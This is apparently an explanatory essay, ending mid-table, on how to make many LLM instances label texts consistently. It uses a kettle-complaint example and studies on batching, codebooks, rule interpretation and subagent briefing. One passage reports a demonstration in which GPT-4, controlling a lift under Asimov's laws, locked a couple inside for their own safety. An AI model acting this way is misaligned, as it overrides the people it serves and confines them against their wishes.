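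Differences in strictness can return when each worker reads a pile. Xie and Alanwar stopped their small models partway through a batch, lowered the verdicts the models had already written by one level, and left the texts unchanged. This changed 8 to 54% of the decisions on the next item. A worker that starts leniently may therefore stay lenient for the rest of its pile. The pile can also cause case-specific reactions, if the other items in it change how a worker judges near misses but not late deliveries.

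This kind of variation also makes totals less stable. Suppose each of the twenty workers has five borderline complaints and settles on one meaning of "serious" at the start. With probability 0.6 it flags all five, and otherwise it flags none. Each borderline complaint still has a 60% chance of being flagged, but the standard deviation of the number of borderline flags rises from 5 to 11. If a single instance read all 1,000 complaints this way, it would flag either all 100 borderline ones or none.

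Whole runs of the same model sometimes differ widely. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, GPT-5 Pro twice screened full papers on infections around artificial joints. Its kappa was 0.40 in one trial and 0.92 in the other, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.84 both times. A different reading of one criterion could have caused the gap, but two trials aren't enough to establish that.

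All three kinds of noise can arise between different models. When Xie and Alanwar's models judged the same 2,000 comments one at a time, one flagged 48% as harmful and another 59%, a difference in overall strictness. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a difference closer to pattern noise when several models applied the social network Bluesky's moderation policy. Two models tended to cite the same rules when they reached the same decision, but sharply different rules when they disagreed.

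### One item per call or a batch

Giving each item its own call removes the influence of other items, so it is the most direct way to treat similar cases alike. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* contrasts this with human screening, where reviewers' criteria can drift as they work through a long list.

The main reasons to screen papers in batches are cost and speed, and large batches often don't reduce overall accuracy. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* found that recent models could screen papers in large batches without a substantial loss of performance. But across Hida and colleagues' five reviews, batching changed 6 to 27% of Llama's individual decisions and 1 to 14% of GPT-5-mini's. They ran each condition only once, so these figures include some run-to-run variation.

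Making the batches smaller helps only somewhat. With five items per prompt, Xie and Alanwar's small models differed from their single-item decisions on 9 to 16% of items, compared with 12 to 23% for batches of fifty. Batching did little harm when the task was easy. When the task was to decide whether a restaurant or shop review deserved at least four stars, a new batch changed only about 3 to 4% of decisions.

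Caching has made single-item calls much cheaper, because providers charge less for the part of a prompt that the server has already processed. Xie and Alanwar report that Anthropic's models and OpenAI's recent ones charge at most a tenth of the normal price for it. Suppose the brief is 2,000 tokens long and each complaint is 200. Measured in input tokens at the normal price, a single-item call costs 2,200 without caching and 400 with it. A batch of fifty costs 240 per complaint, or 204 if the brief is cached. To get the discount, the company must put the brief before the complaint, and the brief must reach the provider's minimum length, which varies from 512 to 4,096 tokens by model.

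Single-item verdicts are more uniform but not always more accurate. Xie and Alanwar looked at items that got one verdict alone and another in most of fifteen batches. In four of ten combinations of model and task, the batch verdict matched the human label more often than the single-item verdict did. Single calls still seem worth the extra cost for the kettle company, at least for the safety flag. It could keep batches for choices that matter less, such as whether a letter is about delivery or billing.

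### Random allotment and order

If the company uses batches, assigning complaints to them at random keeps comparisons between branches such as Leeds and Bristol fair, though it doesn't give an individual customer a fairer reading. It also gives every batch a similar mix of complaints, which matters if workers judge complaints relative to their neighbours. In Hida and colleagues' tests, batching made Llama include more papers in the four reviews where few were relevant, and 25 percentage points fewer in the one review where about half were relevant. They suggest that the model may drift towards including a middling share of papers, although their design can't confirm this. If that happened with complaints, batching them by branch would make a dangerous branch look more like the others.

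Telling the model what share of papers to expect to be relevant wasn't a reliable fix. When Hida and colleagues added the true share to the prompt, Llama changed none of its 6,642 batched decisions. GPT-5-mini changed some, but without consistent improvement.

Shuffling the complaints once and saving the order makes a test easier to repeat, because the company can later reconstruct exactly what worker 3 read. But using the same order in every test would hide the effect of position, because complaint 112 would always come after the same complaints. Within each complaint, every worker should see the product, date and customer's letter in the same order, since varying it adds differences that have nothing to do with the complaint.

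Comparisons between two items need more care. If the older design always comes first, a preference for the first position looks like a preference for the older design, and a rerun will repeat the mistake. Yagubyan recommends randomizing the order. When there are few comparisons, it's better to run each in both orders to see whether the verdict depends on position.

### Reasons before the verdict

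An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, whereas reasons requested first could. The order matters less for models that reason before they start their answer.

Writing out reasons can also make verdicts vary more, because the verdict may depend on which reason the worker writes first. Yagubyan's second prompt asked the models to think step by step, and it generally made their verdicts less consistent. This isn't a clean test of written reasons, because the prompt's other wording also changed and it asked the models to output only the verdict. A form may limit the problem by having every worker record the same facts before deciding, such as what broke, whether anyone was hurt and whether someone could have been.

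Workers should also record on the form which rule decided the verdict. If worker 3 cites a rule about possible injuries and worker 18 cites one about refunds, the company knows which part of the brief to clarify. Adam and colleagues caution that a model's written justification isn't a reliable account of how it reached its rating. The cited rule is therefore a possible explanation, which the investigator can test by rerunning the case with a clearer rule.

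### Scales and yes-or-no questions

Each level on a scale adds a boundary where verdicts can differ. When Xie and Alanwar put the same reviews into new batches, 16 to 21% received a different star rating, but at most 4% crossed the line between three and four stars. If the company only needs to know which complaints go to the safety team, a grade from 1 to 5 mostly adds differences that nobody will use.

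When the company does need degrees, for instance to decide which customers to call first, each point on the scale should have a description. "4: hot liquid or a sharp part could have reached someone" is easier to apply consistently than "4: quite serious". Descriptions don't remove all the variation. GPT-5-mini's ratings still varied between "low" and "probably low", even though its guide set out criteria for every level. Without descriptions, however, small differences in score mean very little. On Yagubyan's ten-point scale, which had no descriptions, a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap between the two responses.

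Yes-or-no questions work best when each covers one thing. "Is this complaint serious?" combines several judgments, but a worker can often answer "Did hot liquid escape?" and "Did the customer report an injury?" from the letter. Software can then apply the company's rule to the answers. Separate questions also reduce the chance that a worker overlooks something. In an open-ended review, the model gives no verdict on a problem it doesn't mention. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that repeated runs of one model detected most code defects unreliably.

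Asking more questions also gives the answers more chances to vary. If each of four answers independently stays the same between two runs 95% of the time, all four will match only 81% of the time. This variation doesn't matter much if the rule depends on only one or two of the answers. If the rule is "flag if hot liquid escaped or someone was hurt", a worker can give a different purchase date on the second run without changing what happens to the customer.

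## Writing conventions that settle borderline cases

A rule such as "flag if hot liquid escaped or someone was hurt" takes a minute to write. It is harder to notice that the brief needs one, because the person who wrote "flag the serious complaints" knew what she meant and didn't see that the words could mean something else. Looking for disagreements between workers is a good way to find these gaps.

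Even careful instructions often leave conventions out. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a *codebook*, a set of written instructions for sorting texts into categories, on how European governments claim credit or shift blame. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while other people who worked from the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some cases in discussion without writing the answers down. An instance, like the second group, has only the text.

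### From a disagreement to a ruling

The company can find and fill the gaps in its brief in five steps.

1. Run a pilot with the current brief. Draw 200 complaints at random and have five new instances judge each one. With the mix from the earlier example, in which one complaint in ten is borderline, about 27 complaints will get mixed verdicts: 18 borderline ones and 9 clear ones with a stray answer.

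2. Collect the disagreements, including some that reruns can't produce because every instance of the model fills the gap in the same way. A model from another company may read the word differently, and so may a colleague who judges thirty complaints without seeing the models' answers.

3. Find the choice behind each disagreement. It helps to finish the sentence "It depends on whether...". For the two kettles, it depends on whether a near miss counts.

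4. Write a ruling for each choice, with a reason and an example, starting with the choice that caused the most disagreements.

5. Run the new brief on fresh complaints, then on the old ones. A ruling that someone wrote because of complaint 112 will probably settle complaint 112, so only fresh complaints can show whether it works more widely. The old ones show whether it has spoiled verdicts that were right before.

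Disagreement between models helps identify the cases that people also find hard. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three people apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where people agreed most, two models picked at random would disagree about 7.5% of the time on texts that all three people judged alike, and 25% of the time on texts that divided them.

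Not every disagreement calls for a new rule. Tai and Li sort them into four kinds, which would look like this in the kettle company's pilot:

- Model error: the rule is clear, but a worker overlooked a burn in the fourth paragraph of a letter.
- A problem with the reference answers: the safety team itself gave different verdicts on two nearly identical complaints.
- Faulty wording: one line of the brief mentions "injuries" and another "injuries that needed treatment". Someone can repair this without changing what the company wants.
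- An undecided question: nobody at the company has ever considered whether near misses count. Someone with the authority to decide has to do so.

One of Tai and Li's cases is a codebook for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. Llama 3.3 70B did worst on the category "Other", which the codebook described mostly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere. The entry for assassinations added to the problem because it covered any body found with bullet wounds, whether or not anyone had singled out the victim. Tai and Li gave "Other" two positive conditions, restricted assassinations to reports that indicate deliberate targeting, and tested the new wording on 1,045 fresh reports. F1, which measures how well the model's labels for a category overlap with the reference labels, rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "Other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for riots, whose entry they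 hadn't changed. The average over all twelve categories hardly changed.

They left the wording of another weak category unchanged. The model often seemed to mislabel security forces' attacks on civilians, but the reference labels were inconsistent too, with different labels on near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses. New wording might have improved the score without making the category clearer.

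#### Getting the rulings out of people

Experts who can label cases correctly may not be good at writing rules for them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using experts' time. Two education specialists had written a codebook for labelling what tutors say to pupils, with 29 kinds of teaching move, and had then spent six months improving it. The researchers had six models from different companies apply the first version to 6,595 remarks by tutors. They picked out the cases on which the models disagreed most, and a model revised the codebook with or without the specialists' help. The six models then applied each version to 4,032 other remarks that the specialists had labelled.

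| Source of the revision | Match with the specialists' labels |
|---|---|
| None (first version) | 53.4% |
| A model alone | 53.1% |
| Specialists edited the model's proposals | 52.0 to 53.7% |
| Specialists answered questions about unclear rules | 55.2 to 60.5% |
| Specialists labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Specialists' own six months of revision | 57.8% |

Labelling 60 disputed cases took each specialist a little under three hours. Both had already done the six months of work by then, so the result doesn't show that three hours of labelling can replace it. The result also comes from one project with two specialists, and it measures how well the models' combined labels matched the specialists', not how well instances agreed with each other. Still, it suggests that the kettle company's safety officer could decide the 27 disputed complaints, writing a sentence of explanation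 for each, and a model could turn her decisions into draft rules.

The questions in the fourth row are still worth borrowing. For each category, they cover its core, what must be present, what looks similar but doesn't count, where the border with the nearest category lies, what to do when a text fits only in part, and how to treat unusual cases. The specialists found these questions more tiring than the other tasks but rated them highest for bringing out distinctions they hadn't considered.

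#### Testing on fresh items

New rules often help less than hoped, and they can cause new errors. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had models mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in medical abstracts. Giving the models the original human guidelines raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.27, depending on the model and dataset. A model then revised the guidelines based on errors in ten pilot documents, which added only 0.01 to 0.03 on 100 other documents. In one round, a new rule cut a common kind of omission in the pilot from seven cases to one and corrected five errors of another kind, but it also made the model mark phrases that weren't diseases. When a revision didn't improve results on the pilot documents, the researchers discarded it and stopped. They suspect that ten documents were too few.

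### A worked set of conventions

After a pilot, "flag serious complaints" might become the following six rules.

| | Rule | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag the complaint if the product injured someone, or if something happened that could have injured a person in normal use. | The safety team wants to fix a fault before it hurts anybody. | A kettle handle breaks during pouring and the water misses the customer: flag. |
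| 2 | Flag a fault that hasn't caused an accident yet if it could expose someone to boiling liquid, a blade, fire or an electric shock. | The next customer may not notice it in time. | A loose handle on an unused kettle: flag. A loose handle on a bread bin: do not flag. |
| 3 | Do not flag problems with delivery, billing, appearance or staff, or a product that simply stops working. | Other teams deal with these. | A toaster no longer heats up: do not flag. |
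| 4 | Ignore the customer's tone and judge what happened. | Calm people get burnt too. | A furious letter about a scratched lid: do not flag. |
| 5 | If the customer doesn't mention injuries, record "not stated" and judge the event or fault. If she describes neither, answer "unclear". | Silence doesn't mean that nobody was hurt. | "Your kettle is dangerous, I want a refund", and nothing else: unclear. |
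| 6 | If one rule leads to a flag and another doesn't, flag. | An unnecessary flag costs a few minutes, and a missed one could cost a burn. | A letter about a late parcel also mentions sparks from the plug: flag. |

Under rule 1, workers 3 and 18 should now flag both kettle complaints. If the safety team could handle only ten flags a week, the company might instead limit rule 1 to actual injuries and reverse the default in rule 6.

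A second pilot will probably find gaps in the new text. Suppose a customer fills her kettle past the line and boiling water spits onto the counter. Some workers flag the complaint and others don't, because rule 1 doesn't define "normal use". The safety officer decides that normal use includes common mistakes, such as overfilling, but not altering the product. The officer adds this definition to rule 1, with the overfilled kettle as an example.

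The "unclear" answer in rule 5 takes some staff time, because a person has to read those letters. Without it, workers would have to guess, or the company would have to decide in advance how to count unclear letters. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category, for example by counting them all as "no", can raise agreement while making the results less valid. They propose reporting a range instead. If workers flag 120 complaints as serious and find 15 unclear, the company can report between 120 and 135 serious complaints until someone has followed up the 15.

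### Paragraphs and long documents

Berlin and Swanda (2026), of Cisco, tested much longer conventions in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They compared short definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with a detailed document for each category.

The short definition of harassment is a paragraph that lists examples such as threats, bullying and stalking. The full document is more than 300 lines long. Under it, a conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. The document also has rulings on the borders with neighbouring categories, worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and a list of edge cases that the team extends each time it investigates a disagreement. Another entry sets how readily to flag when the evidence is uncertain. The team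 wrote these documents much as in the five steps above, with a model tracing disagreements to particular passages and drafting changes for a person to approve.

For each category, the researchers took 1,200 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Their existing system had marked 200 of these as suspicious and passed the other 1,000. Six models judged every conversation once with the paragraph and once with the full document. Each time, they gave one verdict on intent (whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm) and one on content (whether harmful material appeared). The researchers compared the other five models with Claude Opus 4.6, the *anchor*. The table shows disagreements with the anchor per 1,000 conversations for the harassment category.

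| Model | Intent, paragraph | Intent, full document | Content, paragraph | Content, full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 66.2 | 6.8 |
| Safeguard 20B | 15.3 | 2.8 | 29.3 | 1.9 |

The largest fall in disagreement in the study was for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 22.9 to 0.4, a factor of 57. Disagreement also fell in every other comparison, but by less where the paragraph had already worked well. For example, Gemini's disagreement on hateful content fell from 2.5 to 1.7.

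These rates describe ordinary traffic, in which harassment is rare. The researchers weighted their sample so that the 200 suspicious conversations counted for only 0.88% of the total. A disagreement on one of them therefore adds about 0.04 to the rate per 1,000, while a disagreement on one of the 1,000 others adds about 1. At a rate of 0.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus must have agreed on all 1,000 ordinary conversations and disagreed on about nine of the 200 suspicious ones (4 to 5%). With the paragraph, the rate was 22.9, and they must have disagreed on at least 14 of the ordinary conversations, because the suspicious ones could add no more than 8.8.

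Much of the improvement therefore came from conversations that the existing system had passed as harmless. This fits Berlin and Swanda's explanation that the full documents exclude fiction without a real target, hostility towards the chatbot, breaches of civil law and security questions with a legitimate use. It suggests that the exclusions in the kettle company's rules 3 and 4 may matter as much as the definition in rule 1.

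#### The 191 disagreements that remained

Even with the full documents, Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini disagreed 191 times over the three categories and both verdicts. Berlin and Swanda read a random sample of these disagreements and judged most to be truly ambiguous. Typically, each model cited a different, real passage of the document. The largest group, with more than 30 cases, involved role play directed at real people. In more than 20 cases, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use. More than 15 involved a chatbot abusing its user, which the rule about targets didn't cover.

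In one case, a user asked how to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on his own machines "for learning", and how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus accepted the educational purpose, but the other five models treated it as a request for help with a crime. The document allows for a plausible lawful purpose but doesn't settle how much suspicion the wish to avoid detection should raise.

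The entry on uncertainty didn't resolve such cases. Under it, models should flag harassment only when all the elements are "unambiguously present", but two models can differ over what is ambiguous. "When in doubt, flag" would have the same weakness in the kettle company's brief, because workers may differ over when they are in doubt. Rule 6 partly avoids this because it applies when two rules conflict, which is easier to check than whether a worker is in doubt.

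#### Models and people with the same document

Berlin and Swanda also compared three models with three human annotators. Both groups used the full documents to judge 392 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for safety tests. When judging intent for non-violent crime, the models were not unanimous on 84 requests per 1,000, while the humans were not unanimous on 301. The gap was smaller for hate speech (14 for the models, 23 for the humans) and harassment (38 for the models, 43 for the humans).

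One misreading may explain most of the large gap. The document counts piracy as a crime, but three of the project's four annotators didn't flag a request to download a film without paying. HarmBench contains about 100 similar requests, a quarter of the sample. The researchers also found that annotators often chose only one category for a request when several applied, whereas each model judged one category at a time.

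A clear document can still classify cases wrongly. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures and missed 26 (65%) of the HarmBench requests that people had labelled as harassment. Of these, 17 asked for invented, defamatory claims about named politicians. After a series of narrow changes, the share missed fell to 48%.

#### What the study leaves open

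Each model judged each conversation only once with each definition, so the study measures disagreement between models, not between instances of the same model. If runs are independent, the difference formula from the section on measurement implies that two models disagree at least as often as the average of their separate run-to-run disagreement rates. With the full harassment document, the average run-to-run rate of GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus for intent was therefore probably no higher than about 0.4 per 1,000. But with the paragraph, it could have been anything up to 22.9 per 1,000, so these figures don't show how much the document improved agreement between instances of one model.

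Some of the fall may also come from flagging fewer cases. In one sample, the full harassment document yielded only 16 positive cases, and Berlin and Swanda report no measure corrected for chance, such as kappa. They didn't test which parts of the documents help, so the benefit could come from the definitions, the exclusions, the examples or all of them together. Every test concerned content moderation, and results may differ for complaints or contracts.

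### Telling instances how to read a rule

Another way to reduce disagreement is to leave the rule unchanged and tell every instance how to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from law, where courts follow established principles for reading statutes.

They first measured how much models disagree without such help. Five open models judged whether responses in 1,000 WildChat conversations complied with each of 56 rules, which the researchers had adapted from the principles Anthropic published for Claude. At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules. The figure was above 85% for two rules, one of which requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

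It isn't obvious how to apply that to a cake recipe, which does no harm to humanity but doesn't indicate any desire to benefit it either. Much of the disagreement may come from cases like this, where a rule has nothing to do with the conversation and doesn't settle whether an irrelevant response complies.

The researchers then took the five rules with the most disagreement and tested twelve ways of reading them on 5,000 conversations. One was to keep narrowly to the words, another was to follow the rule's broader purpose, and the other ten came from more specific legal principles. In each test, all five models received the same instruction. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models were not told how to read the rule. Almost any instruction reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for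 the rule about humanity's benefit.

Without an instruction, the models usually favoured broad readings, though for a few rules most of them favoured narrow ones. A narrow reading of "injured" would require a wound, while a broad one might include a bad fright. If the company has no time to define every word, a line such as "read these rules by their purpose, which is to find faults that could hurt people" may make the workers' decisions more consistent. The researchers tested only five rules, chosen for causing a lot of disagreement, and the models are now old.

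#### Rewriting the rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues also had a small model rewrite five rules to make them less open to interpretation. This time a single model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged compliance under each of the twelve ways of reading, which stood in for twelve interpreters. The table gives the average entropy of the twelve verdicts, where lower entropy means more agreement.

| Original rule: the response must... | Rewritten rule: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
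|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
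| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three changes turn a duty into a prohibition. A cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so on a strict reading it breaks the original rule, but it clearly follows the new one because it doesn't promote torture. The new wording settles the irrelevant cases, which are probably the most common.

The rewording also changes what the rule requires. A neutral account of the slave trade might violate a duty to oppose slavery but would satisfy a ban on promoting it. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table. Still, the procedure selects for agreement and similar wording, and it doesn't directly measure what the rule's author wanted. A company that lets a model rewrite its rules for consistency should have the safety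 officer check a few cases where the old and new versions give different verdicts.

### Clearer rules don't help every model

Nakamura and colleagues tested a clearer codebook on one of their 14 tasks, which was to judge whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics. With the original instructions, alpha among the three people was only about 0.27. The new codebook added clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. When the three people judged the same 100 texts again, alpha rose to about 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the people, and several had an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small, older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the new instructions.

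The improvement among people may overstate the effect of the revision, because the three people were the researchers who had written it and they had seen the texts before. The models had no such advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the wording helped, although it too depends on the people's new labels. The result also covers only one task and compares different models and people, not runs of one model.

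Small models also had trouble in the Cisco study. GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus much more often than GPT-5.4 Mini did, even with the full documents. When Nano and Opus disagreed over whether to flag a conversation at all, Nano was the one that flagged it 93% of the time. According to Berlin and Swanda, Nano reacted to harmful-sounding words and didn't apply the exceptions that followed, for instance treating fictional characters as real targets. A company that uses a very small model to save money may be better off with short, separate questions than with a long document full of exceptions.

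A clause can also help one capable model and hurt another. Tai and Li revised the codebook about political credit after seeing Gemma 4 31B's errors on statements that share credit between governments. On fresh statements, the new clause raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044. It lowered Llama's F1 by 0.029 in the same category and by 0.054 for statements in which a government claims credit for itself. By contrast, the changes to the Pakistan codebook, which they had developed with Llama, also helped Gemma.

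One possible explanation is that the Pakistan changes filled a gap in the text, while the later clause corrected a tendency in Gemma that was absent in Llama. The study measured agreement with human labels, so Llama may have become less accurate without becoming less consistent. Either way, a company that changes models should repeat the pilot before relying on its old conventions.

### Rules, examples and reasons

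None of these studies isolates the effect of adding rules, examples or reasons to the same instructions, so any advice on how to mix them is partly guesswork. A rule covers unlisted cases, but its wording may be ambiguous. An example settles its own case, but workers may copy the wrong feature of it, such as flagging every complaint about a kettle because the example mentioned one. A reason helps with cases the author didn't foresee, but two workers can apply the same reason and reach different verdicts.

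The results from the tutoring project favour combining specific cases with general guidance. The best codebook was general guidance that a model had written from specific cases with reasons. Among the versions based on the specialists' answers, giving the model a summary of recurring problems also worked better than giving it the raw disputed cases (58.0% against 55.2%).

Examples seem most useful in pairs, with one just on each side of the line. Each entry in the tutoring codebook had room for borderline cases that qualify and similar ones that don't. Rule 2 pairs a loose handle on a kettle with one on a bread bin, which shows workers that the decision depends on the danger rather than the handle.

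Kim and colleagues had their model draft each rule in the form "if a condition holds, then do this, except in these cases." The exception is meant to keep a rule from being applied too broadly. Rule 1 in this form would be "If something happened that could have injured a person in normal use, then flag the complaint, except if the customer had altered the product." This is stiffer than ordinary prose, but a worker can check the three parts one at a time.

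#### Precision and length

Precise texts tend to be long, but length alone doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty for the stronger models in the Cisco study, since GPT-5.4 Mini handled documents of over 300 lines about as well as GPT-5.4. Berlin and Swanda think the limit is how reliably a model can carry out the decision steps, and they expect trouble as lists of exceptions grow.

Every added clause can also contradict an earlier one. In the codebook about political credit, one clause classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as neutral, while another allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. A promise that named a particular government fitted both clauses. Tai and Li removed the conflict by making "must" and "should" statements neutral only if they credit nobody in particular. On 321 new statements, Llama's F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.65 for shared credit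 and fell by about 0.02 for the neutral category.

Each additional rule usually helps less than the one before. Suppose 60 of the company's 100 borderline complaints depend on whether near misses count, 20 depend on how to treat faults found before use, and the other 20 each raise a different question. Two rules would settle the first 80. Settling the rest would take twenty more rules, which every worker would have to read and which could conflict with the first two. Having a person decide those 20 complaints would take less work.

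### When an open standard is better

A *standard* tells the reader what to aim for and leaves the details open, as in "flag anything that could endanger a customer". Lawmakers sometimes prefer standards because circumstances change and no one can foresee every case. He, Nadeem and colleagues point out that standards work in law partly because courts and agencies can correct bad readings. Twenty workers who can't see each other's verdicts have no such check unless the company provides one.

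An open standard without supervision can go badly wrong. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety.

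Fixed rules can fail in the opposite way. "Flag every letter that contains the word 'burn'" would give consistent verdicts, but it would flag a letter about burnt toast and miss one about a scald. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a general tension, in which mechanical rules are easy to repeat but often fail to capture the concept the researcher wanted to measure.

A fixed rule seems better when cases are numerous and similar, someone will add up or compare the verdicts, and nobody will review most of them. A standard is better when cases are rare or new and a person will look at the result. The kettle company needs both, because no list of hazards can anticipate every fault in future products. It could add a seventh rule: "If the complaint describes a danger that these rules don't cover, flag it and write 'not covered'." Workers will apply this rule less consistently than the others,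 so the safety officer should read every complaint marked "not covered". If five describe fumes from the same coffee machine, she can write a rule about fumes.

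## Stating the conventions once for every instance

There are three ways to handle the kettle company's six rules when briefing its twenty workers. The orchestrator can explain the rules in its own words in each brief, it can leave them out so that each worker has to infer what the company wants, or every worker can receive the same text, followed by the complaints.

### Twenty chances to get a rule wrong

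Suppose the orchestrator is a model that writes twenty briefs, and each brief states the rule about near misses correctly with probability 0.98. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty briefs are right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

In about one job in three, at least one worker will judge by a different rule. With six rules there are 120 chances to make a mistake, and the probability that every brief is right falls to about 0.09. To get one rule into all twenty briefs 95% of the time, the orchestrator could get it wrong in only about one brief in 390.

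The 0.98 is an assumption, and real errors may not be independent, since one orchestrator writes all the briefs. But small changes in wording are easy to make and hard to spot. Rule 1 covers anything that "could have injured a person in normal use". If the orchestrator shortens this to "injuries and likely injuries" in worker 18's brief, worker 18 may not flag complaint 871, because the water missed the customer. If it writes "anything dangerous" in another brief, that worker may flag a letter that calls a kettle dangerous but describes no fault, though rule 5 treats such a letter as unclear.

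Leaving the workers to infer the rule is much worse. If each has a 60% chance of deciding that near misses count, all twenty will agree in about one job in 27,000.

A single shared text gives every worker the same rule, though that rule could be wrong. If whoever writes the text also makes a mistake 2% of the time, the average number of misinformed workers is still 0.4 per job. When the twenty rewritten briefs contain a mistake, usually only one worker is misinformed, while a mistake in the shared text misinforms all twenty, which happens in one job out of fifty. The shared text is still better because the safety officer can check one page before the job starts and is unlikely to read twenty.

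### Cognition's argument about implicit decisions

Even accurate copying can't pass on a decision that nobody has noticed. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding tool Devin, argued in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that this makes parallel work fragile. In his example, an orchestrator divides up the work of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The worker assigned the background misunderstands its task and draws something like Super Mario Bros. Another worker makes a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game and moves nothing like the original. A final instance then has to fit the two together. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares this to a game of telephone.

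Yan recommends giving both workers the full record rather than only the original request. In practice, the request usually develops over a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have looked things up before it divided the work. Workers with the full record can still draw the bird and the background in different styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. In 2025 his default was therefore a single instance that does everything in order.

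The principle applies to complaints as well. When worker 18 leaves complaint 871 unflagged, it has in effect decided that near misses don't count, even if its output never mentions them. But shared rules work better for complaints than for games. A game involves hundreds of choices that each come up once or twice, and writing them all down in advance would amount to designing the game. The same few choices recur across the complaints, so a page of rules can settle most of them.

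Yan (2026) revised his view ten months later in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that Cognition now runs systems in which several instances search, advise or review while only one makes changes. He still thinks most systems with many parallel writers don't work well. The complaint workers only read, but someone will add up their verdicts, and two verdicts based on different rules conflict just as two edits do.

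Cognition also lets one instance manage others, and Yan describes two habits the company had to correct in the managers. They gave overly detailed instructions about unfamiliar code, and they wrote as if their workers had information that only the manager had. An orchestrator with the second habit might leave the near-miss rule out of a brief because the rule is already in its own context. These are one company's observations about its own product, and Yan gives no figures for them.

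Cognition's reviewing instance worked best when it started without any of the programming instance's context. For the complaints, this suggests giving every worker the same rules but not the other workers' verdicts and reasons.

#### What a team loses by negotiating

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when instances have to reach a common decision among themselves. Teams of one to five instances of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) worked through sets of 20 small programming tasks. In one experiment, the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. In the other, the instances chose their own tasks and messaged each other about their choices.

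| Median over all runs | Tasks assigned in advance | Instances choose |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Speed compared with one instance | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Wait for the slowest instance | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams that organised themselves were typically slower than a single instance. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started tasks that depended on unfinished ones. They also sent more messages, so the problem wasn't a lack of communication. Their one advantage was that a fast instance could take over work from a slow one.

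The result of this experiment is only indirect evidence for shared conventions, because the instances had to decide who does what rather than what a word means. It does show that a decision can take less effort when someone makes it once, before the work starts, than when several instances negotiate it as they work.

### What a worker actually receives

Writing the rules once helps only if the software delivers them to every instance. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary worker in Claude Code gets its own system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task), the orchestrator's brief and the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold the team's instructions for every session. Claude Code can also load AGENTS.md, a similar file. The worker doesn't get the orchestrator's conversation or system prompt. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes the same arrangement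 for programs built with Anthropic's toolkit.

Two built-in types of worker, Explore and Plan, skip the main CLAUDE.md files to save time and money. Where the company puts its rules therefore determines which workers see them, including those that start as a copy of the whole conversation:

| Location of the rules | Ordinary worker | Explore or Plan | Copy of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the orchestrator | Only if the orchestrator repeats them | Only if the orchestrator repeats them | Yes |
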